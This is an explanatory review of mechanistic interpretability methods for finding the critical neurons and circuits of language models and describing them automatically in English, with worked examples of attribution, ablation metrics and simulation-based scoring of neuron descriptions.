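# Describing Neural Network Mechanisms Automatically from Their Critical Neurons

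## What is being described, and what does "without labels" mean?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. People design the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, but nobody writes the resulting computation or can simply read it off the weights. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover this computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The early work was mostly manual. In the mid-2010s, researchers inspected the neurons of text-processing networks one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, line length or brackets. Programs now do much of the searching for the parts that matter and, more recently, some of the explaining. In this newer work, a program receives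 the few parts of a network that produce some behaviour and returns an English description of what those parts do and how they work together. The program is given no human-written descriptions of the parts to learn from.

### The parts of a language model

Most of this research concerns transformer language models. These models take in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and compute a score, called a logit, for every token in their vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

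Between the tokens and the logits lie the layers, often a few dozen, and each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, while the MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each position separately, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Each block adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

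$$r_i = r_{i-1} + a_i + m_i$$

where $r_i$ is the stream after layer $i$, and $a_i$ and $m_i$ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks. Because contributions stay in the sum, a component early in the network can affect the logits directly, with nothing in between.

A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP block. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers entering the block and passes it through a simple nonlinear function to produce one number, its activation. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel in an attention block. It assigns a weight to each position up to the current one and carries information over from the positions with high weights. Because its output is a vector, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) leaves attention heads out of its framework, which needs one number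 per unit.

Neurons are also an awkward unit to describe because many are polysemantic, meaning they activate on several unrelated kinds of input. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues more broadly that neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail to map cleanly onto functional roles. One response is to use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Each direction, called a feature, has its own activation, so researchers can describe it much as they would a neuron. A transcoder is similar but approximates what an MLP block computes. Neurons, heads and features all count as components.

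A circuit is the small set of components, with their connections, that produces a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two separate members of a circuit, because the neuron may matter at one position but not the other.

### Finding a circuit and explaining it

Programs could find circuits well before they could explain them. Finding a circuit means selecting components, usually by estimating how much each contributed to an output. The search can be guided by a score, which is how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the candidate circuit is ablated (each activation is replaced with zero or an average). The result is a list of components and weights. It might include a positive link from neuron 1,000 of layer 20 to neuron 3,000 of layer 24, but this doesn't tell a reader what the model computes. Arora, Wu and colleagues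 (2026), in *ADAG*, a system for describing circuits automatically, list the questions still open at that point: what role each component plays, whether the steps amount to an algorithm a person could follow, and whether the circuit allows any generalisation to other outputs.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that there is often no clear ground truth to compare an explanation with, and that equally valid explanations can differ in framing or level of abstraction.

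There were also practical obstacles. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic build attribution graphs, which show the components that mattered for one output on one prompt, with weighted links between them. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of components and tens of thousands of links. The team sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human labels more reliable. They also tried clustering similar components, but no automated method covered all the groupings they needed.

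One of their examples suggests why. The model completes the made-up acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features in the graph are active on the word "digital", each in different cases and contexts. They belong together for this prompt because only the word's first letter matters. If a prompt depended on the meaning of "digital", their differences might matter too. The right grouping depends on the question, which a person looking at the graph has in mind.

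*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) estimates that fully annotating one graph by hand takes as much as one to two researcher-hours. The figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who wrote that the overall picture is usually clear within that time, but that validation takes longer. Their estimate is an impression from building the tools rather than a timed measurement, and it applies only to the prompts on which the tools worked, about a quarter of those they tried. A 2025 review of circuit research by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others counted over 7,000 attribution graphs on the public site Neuronpedia, each covering a single prompt. At that rate, annotating them all by hand would take one person 7,000 to 14,000 hours, or between three and a half and seven years of full-time work.

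The October 2025 survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) includes a table of description methods. The table lists a language model as the writer of the descriptions in every study of neurons, attention heads or sparse autoencoder features, but lists "human" for both studies of circuits. The survey calls the fully automatic description of arbitrary circuits an open challenge.

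### What a procedure can return

For example, a search might find forty neurons that matter for the answer "Austin" to the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

The simplest output is forty short texts, each describing one component. One might be "active on names of cities in Texas" and another "raises the score of 'Austin'".

Few readers want forty texts, and many of the neurons will do nearly the same job, so a procedure can also group components by role. Researchers call such a group a supernode. Here there might be five, named "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", where "say" marks components that push the model towards an output. Grouping deliberately discards detail, and how much depends on the prompt. On this question, the procedure of Patel and colleagues might put components for the surrounding Southern states in one group and give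 Texas its own.

Neither output shows how the model reaches the answer. That requires a procedure to describe the whole computation. One possible description is that the "Dallas" group activates the "Texas" group, which together with the "capital" group activates "say Austin". This adds to the list of groups the claim that the state is an intermediate step. A rival description is that the model goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" by a memorised association. The same five groups could appear in both descriptions, with "Texas" active but having no effect on the answer in the second, so choosing between them requires experiments.

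*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives a standard from the philosophy of science, by which a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a mechanism, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon. Component descriptions and groupings cover the parts. Only the full account adds the interactions and the organisation, and not every procedure produces one. For example, the system that Haklay and colleagues built returns groups with a description for each, and the reader must still work out how the groups connect.

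### What the absence of labels rules out

"Without labels" means that the program has no example descriptions, written by people, of what particular neurons, attention heads, or other parts of the network under study do.

Separately, most current procedures also do without a fixed list of concepts. Earlier methods relied on one. Network Dissection, a 2017 method for vision networks, used images in which people had marked concepts. For each neuron and concept, it divided the area where the neuron was active and the concept appeared by the area where at least one of these was true. The marks describe images, not neurons, but they limit the possible answers to concepts that someone marked. Feldhus and Kopf object that fixed concept sets in general may miss new representations the model has learned. A language model that writes free text is not restricted to such a set.

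A good deal of human input remains all the same, and three procedures from 2026 show where it enters.

| Procedure | What a person supplies | What language models do |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues (*ADAG*) | A set of prompts, a cut-off for weak components, the number of groups | Describe the groups, which a clustering algorithm has formed |
| Haklay and colleagues | The task, its circuit, 20 prompts | Select experiments on each component, describe it, form the groups |
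| Patel and colleagues | The prompt, a cut-off for weak components, instructions on what makes a useful group | Describe each component, form the groups |

The language model itself is the least visible input. It learned from human text, which may include published papers on the circuit it has to explain. Haklay and colleagues saw signs of this for at least one of their tasks. A description can therefore be based partly on human labels that nobody supplied on purpose.

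Researchers may also compare the machine's descriptions with human ones at the testing stage. The procedure still counts as "without labels" as long as the program has no access to the human descriptions while it writes. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath call a method supervised when it tests a specific hypothesis about a model and unsupervised when it helps to generate hypotheses. A procedure without labels could do either, so "without labels" does not mean the same as "unsupervised" in their sense.

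### Response and role

A description of a component can cover its response or its role. Write $a(x)$ for the component's activation on an input $x$. A description of its response, such as "active on names of cities in Texas", approximates the function $x \mapsto a(x)$ by stating which inputs make the activation high and which do not. A description of its role, such as "raises the score of 'Austin'", states how later components or the output would differ if $a$ were different. Most existing explanations of neurons describe responses, according to Oikarinen and colleagues.

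The two can point in opposite directions. In the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, Lindsey and colleagues often found features that become active just before a particular word is due and then lower that word's score. One of them does this for "Austin". Anyone labelling it from the texts on which it is active would probably write "say Austin", when its direct effect is to discourage that answer. (The team suspects that such features regulate the model's confidence, but is not sure.)

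Subtler errors happen too. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues misread a feature for pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. The two are hard to tell apart in example texts because numbers ending in 6 and 9 always add up to a number ending in 5. But the features are different steps in the computation, and the first feeds the second.

An account of a neuron is mechanistic if it describes the neuron's role. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on the history of the term, traces the word to causal mechanisms, which are functions that turn some variables into others. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic work explains all or part of the change from input to output in terms of such mechanisms among the network's intermediate representations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise contrasts causal processes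 with statistical correlations. A list of texts on which a neuron is active records only a correlation, because it would stay true even if nothing later in the network used the neuron.

The response is still relevant. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) defines a feature's causal role to include both how inputs activate it and how it changes the output. Some procedures explicitly ask for both. In *Circuit Insights* (2025), for example, the instructions give a language model the tokens that activate a neuron and the tokens it promotes and suppresses, then ask for a sentence or two on what triggers the neuron and what it does once triggered. Promoted tokens may not show a component's full role, though. In the Dallas example, the "Texas" group might affect the output mostly through the "say Austin" group, and a list of the tokens it promotes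 directly could miss that. Arora and colleagues, in *ADAG*, try to catch such indirect effects by estimating how much each component contributed to each candidate answer, at any distance in the text.

Unlike responses, roles also change from prompt to prompt. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for a Dallas prompt, one feature is active on text about law and government in Texas. Its connection to law has little to do with finding a state capital, so on that prompt it serves as one more "Texas" feature. On a question about Texan courts, that connection could be what matters. A description of a role therefore holds for some set of prompts, and its scope depends on which prompts the researcher chooses.

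## How are the critical neurons found?

The direct way to test whether a neuron matters is to change its activation, run the model again and see whether the output changes. When the new value comes from a run on a different prompt, researchers call this activation patching. Testing each neuron individually takes a separate run, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta often used in this research, has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), each with a separate activation at every token position. Testing every combination is impossible, because $n$ neurons have $2^n$ subsets. Most procedures therefore estimate the effect of every neuron first, then check a shortlist with real interventions.

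### Estimating a neuron's contribution

The estimate, called an attribution, needs a score to explain. For the unfinished sentence "The parents", the score $m$ might be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". One backward pass, the same calculation that training relies on, gives the gradient of $m$ with respect to every activation at once. The gradient is how fast $m$ would change if that activation changed slightly. The simplest attribution multiplies it by the activation:

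$$\text{attribution}(v) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $v(x)$ is the activation of neuron $v$ on prompt $x$. If the gradient were the same at every value of the activation, this would be exactly the amount by which $m$ falls when the neuron goes to zero. With a second prompt $x'$, here "The parent", $v(x) - v(x')$ takes the place of $v(x)$, and the result estimates the effect of swapping in the activation from the second prompt.

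In a deep network the gradient is rarely that stable. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared these estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts. For the outputs of the MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the estimates are useless there. An older remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations, but requires a backward pass for each point. The paper's own method, relevance patching (RelP), needs only one backward pass and raised the correlation to 0.956.

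RelP leaves the forward pass unchanged but simplifies the model for the backward pass. It treats certain nonlinear quantities as constants, fixed at their values on this prompt. In Llama, these are the attention weights, the factor that normalises the residual stream before each block, and part of each neuron's activation function.

A small example shows what freezing does. Suppose that neurons A and B have activations $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ and that both push the score up. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size (a simplified version of the real normalisation). The rest of the stream contributes 6 in a third direction, so the size is $\sqrt{4 + 9 + 36} = 7$. If A has an output weight of 21 and B has one of 7, then

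$$m = \frac{21a + 7b}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 36}} = \frac{42 + 21}{7} = 9$$

An ordinary gradient accounts for the denominator. A slight increase in $b$ raises the numerator but also makes the stream bigger, which shrinks everything else. The gradients are 2.63 for A and 0.45 for B. RelP holds the denominator at 7, so its gradients are $21/7 = 3$ for A and $7/7 = 1$ for B.

| Neuron | Activation | Real fall in $m$ when the neuron goes to zero | Activation × ordinary gradient | RelP |
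|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| B | 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

B has the higher activation but a smaller effect, so activation alone is not a reliable measure of importance. RelP is closer to the real effect for both neurons, and its two attributions add up to 9, the value of $m$. RelP isn't always closer, because it freezes the stream's size, which would be a bad approximation if B made up most of the stream. In real models, many components contribute to the stream, so one neuron usually changes the stream's size very little.

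Each neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers that both depend on its MLP block's input. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the result is 6, but activation times gradient assigns 6 to each, or 12 in total. RelP therefore also halves the gradient at every such product, so each number gets 3. Without this "half rule", attributions would double each time a path passed through an MLP block.

A neuron may matter because it changes which tokens an attention head attends to. RelP freezes the attention weights, so its scores leave out this effect.

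The choice of method seems to matter more for some tasks than for others. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons on a grammatical task in the small model Pythia-1B, and that all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared RelP with another version of integrated gradients on six tasks and five models, and reports an average overlap of only 0.16 between the two methods' neuron circuits for the same task (the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either).

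### Testing the circuit

Given a ranking, the simplest circuit $C$ is the top $k$ neurons. Two measures show how good it is. Write $m(C)$ for the average score when every component outside $C$ is ablated, $m(M)$ for the score of the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the score when everything is ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

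where $\overline{C}$ is everything except the circuit. Say the intact model scores 5 and the fully ablated one scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.6, its faithfulness is $3.6/4 = 0.9$. If the model without the circuit scores 1.4, completeness is $0.4/4 = 0.1$. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, since completeness measures what the circuit has missed.

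A circuit can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes circuits of up to 50 neurons for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, yet removing that circuit left much of the predicted word's probability intact. Other neurons could evidently produce the same prediction, so an accurate explanation of the circuit could still omit much of how the model makes it.

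*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking of components to target these measures directly, which other attribution methods don't do. Each component gets an adjustable score. At every training step, the program picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components, replaces the activations of the others with those from a contrasting prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because $k$ keeps changing, a single training run produces a ranking that works for circuits of any size, though each task needs its own run. The method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of circuit-finding methods, with a score of 5.6 to the runner-up's 1.95. The score averages faithfulness over circuit sizes, and it can exceed 1 because a circuit without the components that suppress an answer may favour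 that answer more strongly than the whole model does.

### Neurons or learned features?

For several years, most researchers looking for small circuits would have run these tests on sparse autoencoder or transcoder features rather than neurons. If neurons respond to several unrelated things, a neuron circuit ought to be large and hard to read. A finding by Jafari and colleagues seemed to support this. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it.

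Arora and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that such comparisons had used the wrong neurons. Earlier work treated the individual numbers in an MLP block's output vector as neurons. But that vector mixes the contributions of every neuron in the block, and nothing in the architecture gives any one of its numbers a meaning of its own. The activations inside the block are different because the block applies its nonlinear function to each one separately.

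The team tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model must prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the circuit and 40 more to test it. Switching from MLP outputs to MLP activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed most of the remaining gap between these circuits and those built from sparse autoencoder features. With both changes, about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

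This result seriously challenged the belief that neurons are too tangled to use. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them doesn't require training an extra network or accounting for the part of the computation that such a network fails to reproduce. But the result is about circuit size, and a small circuit can still contain tangled neurons. For example, one prominent neuron in the agreement circuit has strongly negative activations on English plural subjects and positive ones on what look like Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to".

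The best evidence on what learned features add comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which examined 13 public transcoders. Many of the transcoders' features were near-copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. In late layers, these copies made up over half of all feature activations. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times were copies of neurons.

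The features that aren't copies are still useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, they took the best-matching unit and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in almost none for neurons. Features also reconstruct a layer's output much more accurately than neurons do. The texts that activate a neuron most strongly are about as coherent as those for a feature, but the texts that activate it more weakly are noticeably more mixed. In one case, three neurons that each had several meanings were active where the model translates the Russian word for "red", and the transcoder had combined neurons into a cleaner "red" feature.

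On this evidence, neurons are a sensible default in a model's later layers, while features are better for rare phrases and perhaps in early layers, where few features are copies of neurons. But a feature that disappears when the transcoder is retrained may reflect the transcoder more than the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents the extra features they found.

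### Groups of neurons that recur

All of these searches begin with a behaviour that a person has chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, started from the neurons instead. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, they looked for groups of neurons that matter together on many prompts, then asked what the groups do.

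The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. On each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last token by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction, ignoring the sign. They kept the top five neurons in each layer. They then built a graph that links two neurons if both make the top five on the same prompts much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. To divide the graph into groups, they ran a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They handled 17 neurons separately as "always on" because these were among the most important on over a fifth of all prompts.

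The groups then had to pass three tests on new prompts. Each test sets some neurons to zero at the last token, in some or all of the layers the group spans, and measures the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The table gives the pass marks and the results for one group, which makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel sound after "an".

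| Test | What the test sets to zero in the chosen layers | Pass mark (KL) | Median for the "an" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | at least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| Sufficiency | Every MLP neuron except the group and the "always on" neurons | at most 0.2 | 0.053 |
| Layer necessity | Every MLP neuron except the "always on" neurons | at least 0.7 | 3.15 |

Layer necessity matters because if a set of layers contributes nothing to a prediction, any group of neurons in those layers will look sufficient.

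The "an" group has six neurons, one in each of six layers between layers 2 and 14. The medians come from 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Deleting the group changed the probability of the model's original top word by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57. Keeping the six, plus four "always on" neurons, and deleting the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers changed it by only 0.08. This is a striking result for so few neurons, but they are "sufficient" only in a narrow sense, because every attention head and all the MLP blocks in the other 26 layers were still working. Oddly, deleting the six neurons did more damage than deleting nearly everything else in their layers. The remaining neurons may push the model towards the wrong words.

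Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six-neuron group on 100 prompts. With only the neuron in layer 14 left, the KL divergence was 0.68, compared with 4.56 for none of the six and 0.06 for all of them. Yet removing any single neuron from the full group, including that one, made almost no difference. Removing the neurons in layers 14 and 5 together raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing the one in layer 12 as well raised it to 2.20. The team calls this "redundant voting". A researcher who deleted neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of the six was critical. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, deleting a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

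At least one group passed the three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts. The figure falls to 8.7% if a single group must account for four or more layers and to 3.3% for twelve or more. When the team shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, the groups still covered about 3% of prompts, so the gain over chance is about seven percentage points. The other prompts may also have such groups that the search missed. The search looked only at the last token, so it can't link the neurons that read the numbers in "2+5=" to the neurons that add them.

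A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, named the groups. For each group, it received up to 100 prompts that passed the tests, along with each prompt's actual next token and the predictions before and after the group was removed. It wrote a one-sentence summary and separately picked a category. Completing common phrases was the largest category, with 42.3% of the groups it classified. Grammar had only 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the prompts they covered.

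The search uses no human labels, but the naming relies on some. The naming instructions contain 23 hand-written categories with examples. They also give expected frequencies for two of the categories, which the team estimated by reviewing 1,378 groups by hand. Shilov and colleagues warn that the names may be wrong or too broad, but their coverage figures don't depend on the names.

### What the selection settles in advance

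By the time a language model writes its first description, the selection has already limited what the description can be about.

The choice of unit matters most. Li and Subramani built a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task from the top 10% of units, then measured how much of it consisted of units that recurred in at least half of the prompts. The median was between 78% and 89% for attention heads and whole MLP blocks, depending on the attribution method, but about 4% for neurons. However, neuron circuits were more specific to their task. Deleting a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than deleting another task's circuit did, compared with 0.7 or 5.4 points for circuits of heads and blocks. Sparse autoencoder features, tested in one model, gave results similar to those for neurons.

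So a description of whole blocks may fit every task equally well, and a description of neurons may not apply to the next prompt. The second problem could be less severe than the 4% figure suggests. A tenth of the neurons in these models is over 20,000, about a hundred times as many as in Llama's agreement circuit, and many of them probably contribute very little. The groups that Shilov and colleagues found do recur, some on thousands of prompts.

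The choice of prompts also limits which neurons can be found, especially when the prompts come in pairs. A neuron that indicates that a verb comes next may have the same activation after "The parents" as after "The parent". Then $v(x) - v(x')$ is zero and so is the neuron's attribution, however much the model depends on it. A circuit found from such pairs can explain why the model chooses a singular or plural verb, but not why it produces a verb at all.

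Thresholds determine how many neurons there are to describe. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues kept neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the total for the top five answers. After they excluded 12 neurons by hand, 257 remained. They then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions for their diagram. In the method of Shilov and colleagues, a neuron that ranks sixth in its layer on every prompt can never join a group.

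Finally, researchers must choose what to put in place of an ablated activation. A neuron's activation may never be zero in normal use, so they often use its average over many prompts or its value on one contrasting prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. When they varied the procedure on published circuits, the faithfulness scores often changed significantly.

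One of those circuits completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Averaging activations over many such sentences erases the names, which vary, but preserves what the sentences share, including that a name should come next. The circuit can therefore score well without including any of the neurons that detect this. A description based on it can cover how the model chooses between John and Mary, but not how it comes to produce a name at all.

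## How is a single component described?

A program that describes a component needs a way to produce candidate descriptions and a rule for choosing among them.

### Choosing the most informative phrase

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, a procedure for vision networks. For each neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most and marks the regions where it is active. Call this set of regions $E$. MILAN then looks for the description $d$ with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI):

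$$\text{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person shown these regions would write $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would write $d$ regardless of the neuron. The second term penalises descriptions that fit almost anything.

One neuron in the network AlexNet shows why this helps. People described its regions as "text", which is true, but the neuron responds specifically to text on screens. Suppose people write "text" with probability 0.20 for this neuron and 0.05 for neurons in general, and "text on screens" with probabilities 0.15 and 0.001. "Text" is the more likely description for this neuron, but its PMI is only 1.4, compared with 5.0 for "text on screens". MILAN actually multiplies $\log p(d)$ by 0.2, because the full penalty discourages common words like "the" and produces clumsy phrases. "Text on screens" still scores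 higher in this example with the reduced penalty.

Both probabilities come from models trained on human descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues collected 60,000 descriptions of about 20,000 neurons in seven vision networks, with three people describing each neuron. MILAN can then describe a network that nobody has annotated, but only because it was trained on annotations of similar networks. It can fail on unfamiliar concepts, as when it labelled brass instruments as noodle dishes. On each of four networks left out of training, choosing descriptions by PMI rather than by $p(d \mid E)$ alone brought them closer to the human ones, though sometimes only slightly.

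### Predicting activations from a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, no longer needed a model trained on descriptions of neurons, because GPT-4 could already write them. They also judged descriptions differently, by asking how well a reader who had only the description could predict the neuron's activations. Their procedure has four steps:

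1. Run the network on a large body of text and collect the excerpts that activate the neuron most.
2. Show these excerpts, with the activations, to a language model (the explainer), which writes a short description.
3. Give the description and some further excerpts to another model (the simulator), which predicts an activation between 0 and 10 for each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

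The simulator's prediction is an average weighted by probability, so if it considers 8 and 10 equally likely, it predicts 9. Write $a_t$ for the real activation on token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ for the predicted one, with bars for averages over all tokens. The simulation score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})(a_t - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}}$$

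Take a neuron that responds strongly to "Dallas" and weakly to "Boston", and two descriptions of it:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "names of cities in Texas" | Predicted from "names of cities" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| beat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boston | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.97** | **0.76** |

The real activations average 2.5, so they differ from their average by 5.5, −2.5, −0.5 and −2.5. For the Texas description, the predictions differ from their own average by 7.5, −2.5, −2.5 and −2.5. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 55, and the score is $55/\sqrt{75 \times 43} = 0.97$. For the broader description, it is $50/\sqrt{100 \times 43} = 0.76$.

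The score ranks the two descriptions correctly, but the broader one still scores well despite being badly wrong about one of the two cities. The research group EleutherAI has criticised the score for this leniency towards broad descriptions. The score also doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so halving all of them wouldn't change it.

Bills and colleagues described every neuron in GPT-2 XL this way. The average score was only 0.15. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but that most of those neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. A low score is hard to interpret because the description may be bad, the simulator may have made poor predictions from a good one, or the neuron may do something that no short description can capture.

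### Training on the score

One way to improve the descriptions is to write many for each neuron and keep the one with the highest score. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, describing positive and negative activations separately. One neuron, for example, is strongly negative on text about the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on words like "eastern" and "east coast".

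Individual descriptions varied widely in quality. For one neuron in the last layer, five attempts by the same explainer scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best attempt described the neuron as responding to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The one that scored 0.08 described it as responding to mentions of stability and reliability, apparently because the explainer treated "stab" as a clue to the meaning.

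Making 25 attempts for each side of every neuron produced about 23 million descriptions to score, and prompting a large model to simulate them all would have been too slow. Choi and colleagues therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations directly. Ideally, it would have been trained on accurate descriptions, but they needed a simulator to select them. So they trained a first simulator on randomly chosen descriptions, used it to pick the best description for each of 2,000 other neurons, and trained a second simulator on those.

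The team also used the score to train the explainer. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it to produce the highest-scoring one directly. The untrained model would have needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match the trained model's results with 50. A smaller open model, trained on the new explainer's best descriptions of 8,000 neurons, did slightly better still. None of this training used human-written descriptions of Llama neurons, although each of GPT-4o-mini's original prompts included a worked example from a set of 19 artificial "neuron puzzles" with known answers. The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

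To compare the results with human work, the researchers had four people describe some neurons, then asked the one with the highest scores, a member of the team, to describe 100. On excerpts held back for the comparison, the machine descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The person could check the score and revise, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, compared with the machine's 25. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions by a similar explainer, which may have given the machine an advantage. With a larger simulator that had no such training, the machine descriptions still scored higher, averaging 0.38 to the human descriptions' 0.34.

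That drop from 0.61 to 0.38 for the same descriptions shows that a simulation score means little unless we know which simulator produced it. Choi and colleagues also warn that their simulator could learn links between wording and activations that make no sense to people. An explainer trained on its scores might then learn to exploit those links.

A more immediate problem for circuits is that a high-scoring description may not apply to the prompt being explained. The explainer receives only the texts that activate a neuron most, and 20 of the 25 scoring excerpts for each neuron are of the same kind (the other 5 are random). But Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with high attributions on a prompt are often active at more ordinary levels there, and neurons tend to respond to a wider mix of things at those levels.

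### Neurons with several meanings

A single description is a poor fit for a neuron that responds to unrelated things, so *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) produces several. GPT-4o writes long descriptions that include every plausible pattern, then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and the condition closest to each group's centre becomes a draft. GPT-4o then revises each draft for up to five rounds. In each round, it receives the earlier versions with their simulation scores and writes eight new candidates, and the program keeps the best.

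The team tested the method on three models, using the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model. Llama's neurons received about five descriptions each, and those of the other two models just over two. Revision raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 over the same method without revision, for example from 0.52 to 0.62 in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. This is good evidence that feedback from the score helps, at least as measured by that score. But Liu and colleagues compare their descriptions with those from Choi and colleagues' method only through examples.

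One of those examples raises doubts about the number of meanings *NeuronScope* finds. For a neuron in layer 5 of Llama, *NeuronScope* produces three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution or event, and the name of any populated place in the world. These look more like one meaning at three levels of breadth than three separate ones. The older method's single description lists Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla and four other American cities, and mentions that a university often appears nearby. All eight are university towns, so the older description seems more accurate. *NeuronScope* can count one pattern several times because it groups the wording of descriptions rather than the texts that activate the neuron.

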